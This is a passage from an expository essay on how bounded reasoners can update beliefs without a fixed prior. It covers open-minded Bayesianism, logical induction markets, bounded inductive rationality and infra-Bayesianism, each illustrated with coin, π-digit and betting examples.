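In the version they settle on, the agent then recalculates as if it had considered the new theory from the start. Suppose the inspector began with equal probabilities for her two original hypotheses and now gives contamination a prior of 1%. Five positives are certain if the strips are contaminated, but had a probability of only about 0.00016 under her original hypotheses together. The posterior probability of contamination is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00016), or about 98%. This seems right, since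 five positives out of five are good evidence of contamination even though she saw the results before she thought of that explanation.

### How newcomers can prevent learning

A Bayesian whose initial list of hypotheses includes the true one will, with probability one, end up predicting as well as that hypothesis does. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that an open-minded agent, which adds hypotheses as they are proposed, has the same guarantee once someone proposes the truth if only finitely many further hypotheses arrive, but not if they keep arriving.

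Hypotheses tailored to the data cause the trouble. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives "fair" a prior of 1/2 and reserves the other 1/2 for new hypotheses. The first new hypothesis gets half the reserve, the second gets a quarter, and so on, so the reserve never runs out. Each one "predicts" every past toss correctly, because its author has already seen them. It also gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss and 1/2 on all later ones.

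After five tosses, "fair" has given the data a probability of 1/32, and the first newcomer gives them a probability of 1. The newcomer's prior is 1/4, half that of "fair", so it is 16 times as probable as "fair" when it arrives. Its advantage over the next newcomer won't last, because from then on it must predict new tosses and loses about half its likelihood at each one. If the second newcomer arrives six tosses later, the third seven tosses after that, and so on, each gets more than 80% of the posterior when it arrives. The agent therefore gives heads a probability above 0.8 infinitely often, although the coin is fair and "fair" was on its list from the start.

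The true hypothesis kept its prior of 1/2 throughout, which would have been enough for convergence if all the newcomers had been on the list from the beginning. The agent would then have used their forecasts from the first toss, and most of them would soon have failed. Instead, the agent gives them credit for tosses made before it added them to the list.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's first repair limits the posterior probability that newcomers can receive. Suppose the first gets 1/4 of the posterior on arrival, the second 1/8, the third 1/16, and so on. Each arrival multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis by one minus the newcomer's share, so all the arrivals together multiply it by

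3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.58

The agent's successive predictions therefore give any run of tosses a probability of at least 0.58 times the true hypothesis's initial weight times the probability of that run under the true hypothesis. The convergence theorem needs only a fixed fraction like this, as it did for the Solomonoff prior. If every new hypothesis could take 1/4 of the weight, the product would shrink to zero and the guarantee would no longer hold.

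Their final, "forward-looking" version returns to a reserve of prior probability, but treats a new hypothesis as if it had made the same predictions about the old data as the agent did. The agent's predictions for the next outcome still converge. However, the food inspector's five positive tests no longer count in favour of contaminated strips, so that hypothesis starts at 1%. Each further positive multiplies its odds against "no precautions" by five, and she needs three more positives before contamination becomes more likely than not. This version protects her from an endless supply of theories made to fit the old data, but she has to give up an inference that seemed perfectly sensible.

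An open-minded agent may still have a fixed prior in one sense. If some rule determines which hypotheses it would add after each possible run of data, and with what weights, then its predictions for the next outcome define a single prior over all runs. Sterkenburg and de Heide use this prior in their proof. But the agent's forecasts about later outcomes can disagree with this prior, because they leave out hypotheses that the agent hasn't thought of yet.

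### Prices that change with thought

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 for a reasoner that improves its credences by thinking as well as by observing. Each day, one program sets prices for tickets on finitely many mathematical sentences, where each ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. A second program keeps proving theorems. Other programs, called traders, decide which tickets to buy and sell, each within a time limit that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

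A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. An outcome counts as possible if it follows from an assignment of truth values to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The prices satisfy Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion if no trader with such a time limit can exploit the market.

Suppose the market charges 60 cents for a sentence and 60 cents for its negation. A trader can sell both for $1.20 and pay out only $1. If the market made this mistake every day, the trader's profit would have no limit, so the two prices must add up to $1 in the long run. The same idea applies to Savage's example. Suppose the market charges 5 cents every day for a ticket on the claim that a new, remote digit of π is a 7. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader that buys every ticket earns an average of 5 cents on each.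 The price must therefore settle at 10 cents if no fast program can predict the digits any better.

Each day, the program that sets the prices combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. The construction keeps the total budget finite by giving the k-th trader a share of 2⁻ᵏ, which applies the halving rule to traders instead of hypotheses about the world.

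On any day the prices cover finitely many sentences and may be incoherent. But the price of each sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent probability function over all sentences that assigns probability 1 to every theorem. No program can compute these limits, by Mercier and colleagues' result on priors over arithmetic. So the reasoner approaches an infinitely complex probability function, even though a finite program sets all its prices.

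On any given day, the reasoner has a finite table of prices and a rule for revising it, but it doesn't have the limiting function as its prior. The table has no price for most sentences, and, as with the Solomonoff prior, no program can compute a bound on the remaining errors that shrinks to zero. It would also be odd to call the limit the reasoner's prior, since the limit contains the results of endless thinking.

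The main guarantee is that fast traders can't keep profiting from the reasoner's mistakes forever. It doesn't apply to any particular day, and the criterion would still hold if we replaced the first trillion days of prices with random numbers. The known method of setting the prices is also far too slow to use.

### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't assign probabilities to hypotheses. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a competing rule that gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

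The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must gather evidence against it by repeatedly following its recommendations. The rewards on these tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a ticket that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Since the agent can't overestimate forever, it must earn 0.6 on average. The tickets pay only 0.5 on average if the agent can't predict the digits, so it has to take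 the sure payment almost every time.

If the sure payment is 0.4, a hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.49 does well on its tests, and the agent learns to take the ticket. In both cases the agent eventually chooses as if the digits were fair coin tosses, without ever assigning a probability to any digit.

The theory also covers a problem in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option its program would choose. If its program would choose the first, the second would be worth 1, so the agent should choose the second. If its program would choose the second, that option would be worth 0, so the agent should choose the first. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent doesn't have to know its choice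 in advance. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to choose that option.

Instead of a prior, the agent keeps a list of hypotheses and a record of how they did when tested. The theory guarantees it a good average reward in the long run, but only for choices judged by their immediate reward. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't determine what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, because that is a single question and the agent learns only from long series. A bounded agent also has to test some hypotheses before others, and over a finite life the order could matter as much as the weights in a prior.

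### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge on the truth assumes that the truth is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is demanding when the agent is only part of the world, because it would need a complete model of something more complex than itself.

A simple coin example shows what can go wrong without the assumption. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* considers an agent that is sure a coin favours either heads or tails, when the coin is fair. Suppose the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 2/3 and 1/3, and start out equally likely. Each heads then doubles the odds of the first hypothesis, and each tails halves them. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more, in which case the agent is at least 99.9% sure of one of its two false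 hypotheses. More tosses tend to make it surer, though from time to time it will switch to favouring the other hypothesis.

Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered coin toss lands heads" is the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd-numbered tosses. The agent values each option by its lowest expected payoff across the set. If it can bet $1 on either side at even odds, it bets on heads at every even-numbered toss. It declines to bet on the odd-numbered tosses because, for either bet, the set contains a distribution under which the bet loses.

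That hypothesis takes one line to state, yet almost all the distributions in its set are infinitely complex. An agent can therefore take account of worlds that no program could compute without having an infinitely complex prior. It can still use a prior by spreading weights over many partial hypotheses and adjusting the weights as evidence comes in. If one of these hypotheses is true, under suitable conditions the agent eventually does about as well as that hypothesis guarantees.

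This guarantee can be low. If the odd-numbered tosses land heads 90% of the time, an agent that relies only on the hypothesis about even-numbered tosses turns down bets that would earn it 80 cents each on average.

Caution makes more sense against an opponent who can predict the agent. Suppose the agent gives each answer to two yes-or-no questions a probability of 1/2. The opponent will ask one of them, and the agent can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with its own bets expects to gain 5 cents. But the opponent knows the answers and always asks a question that the agent will get wrong, if there is one. The agent would be right about both questions a quarter of the time, so it loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian whose set allows for any way of choosing the question declines to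 bet. A Bayesian who suspected that the opponent could predict it would also decline, so the infra-Bayesian approach has an advantage for agents that can't list such dangers in advance.

Another approach is to keep complete hypotheses and make them big enough to include the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior over whole universes, each of which contains the agent. To allow the true universe to be among them, it uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can consult the same device. This restores the convergence guarantee, but no program can compute such an oracle, so a bounded agent can still only approximate the prior.

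A forum objection to infra-Bayesianism is that the original problem may be less serious than it looks, because learning may not need an exact simulation of the world. People predict the tides without modelling every drop of water. Predictions from Laplace's rule of succession never reflect the pattern in 010101…, but they converge to the right proportion of 1s. One more hypothesis would also have solved the problem for the agent with the fair coin.

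The objection is right that rough models often work, but we can't tell from the convergence theorem when they will. The agent with two biased hypotheses also had rough models, each close to the truth, and became almost certain of one or the other. "Every even-numbered toss lands heads" is a rough model too. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to mark which part of the world the model describes, so that the agent can rely on that part without guessing about the rest.
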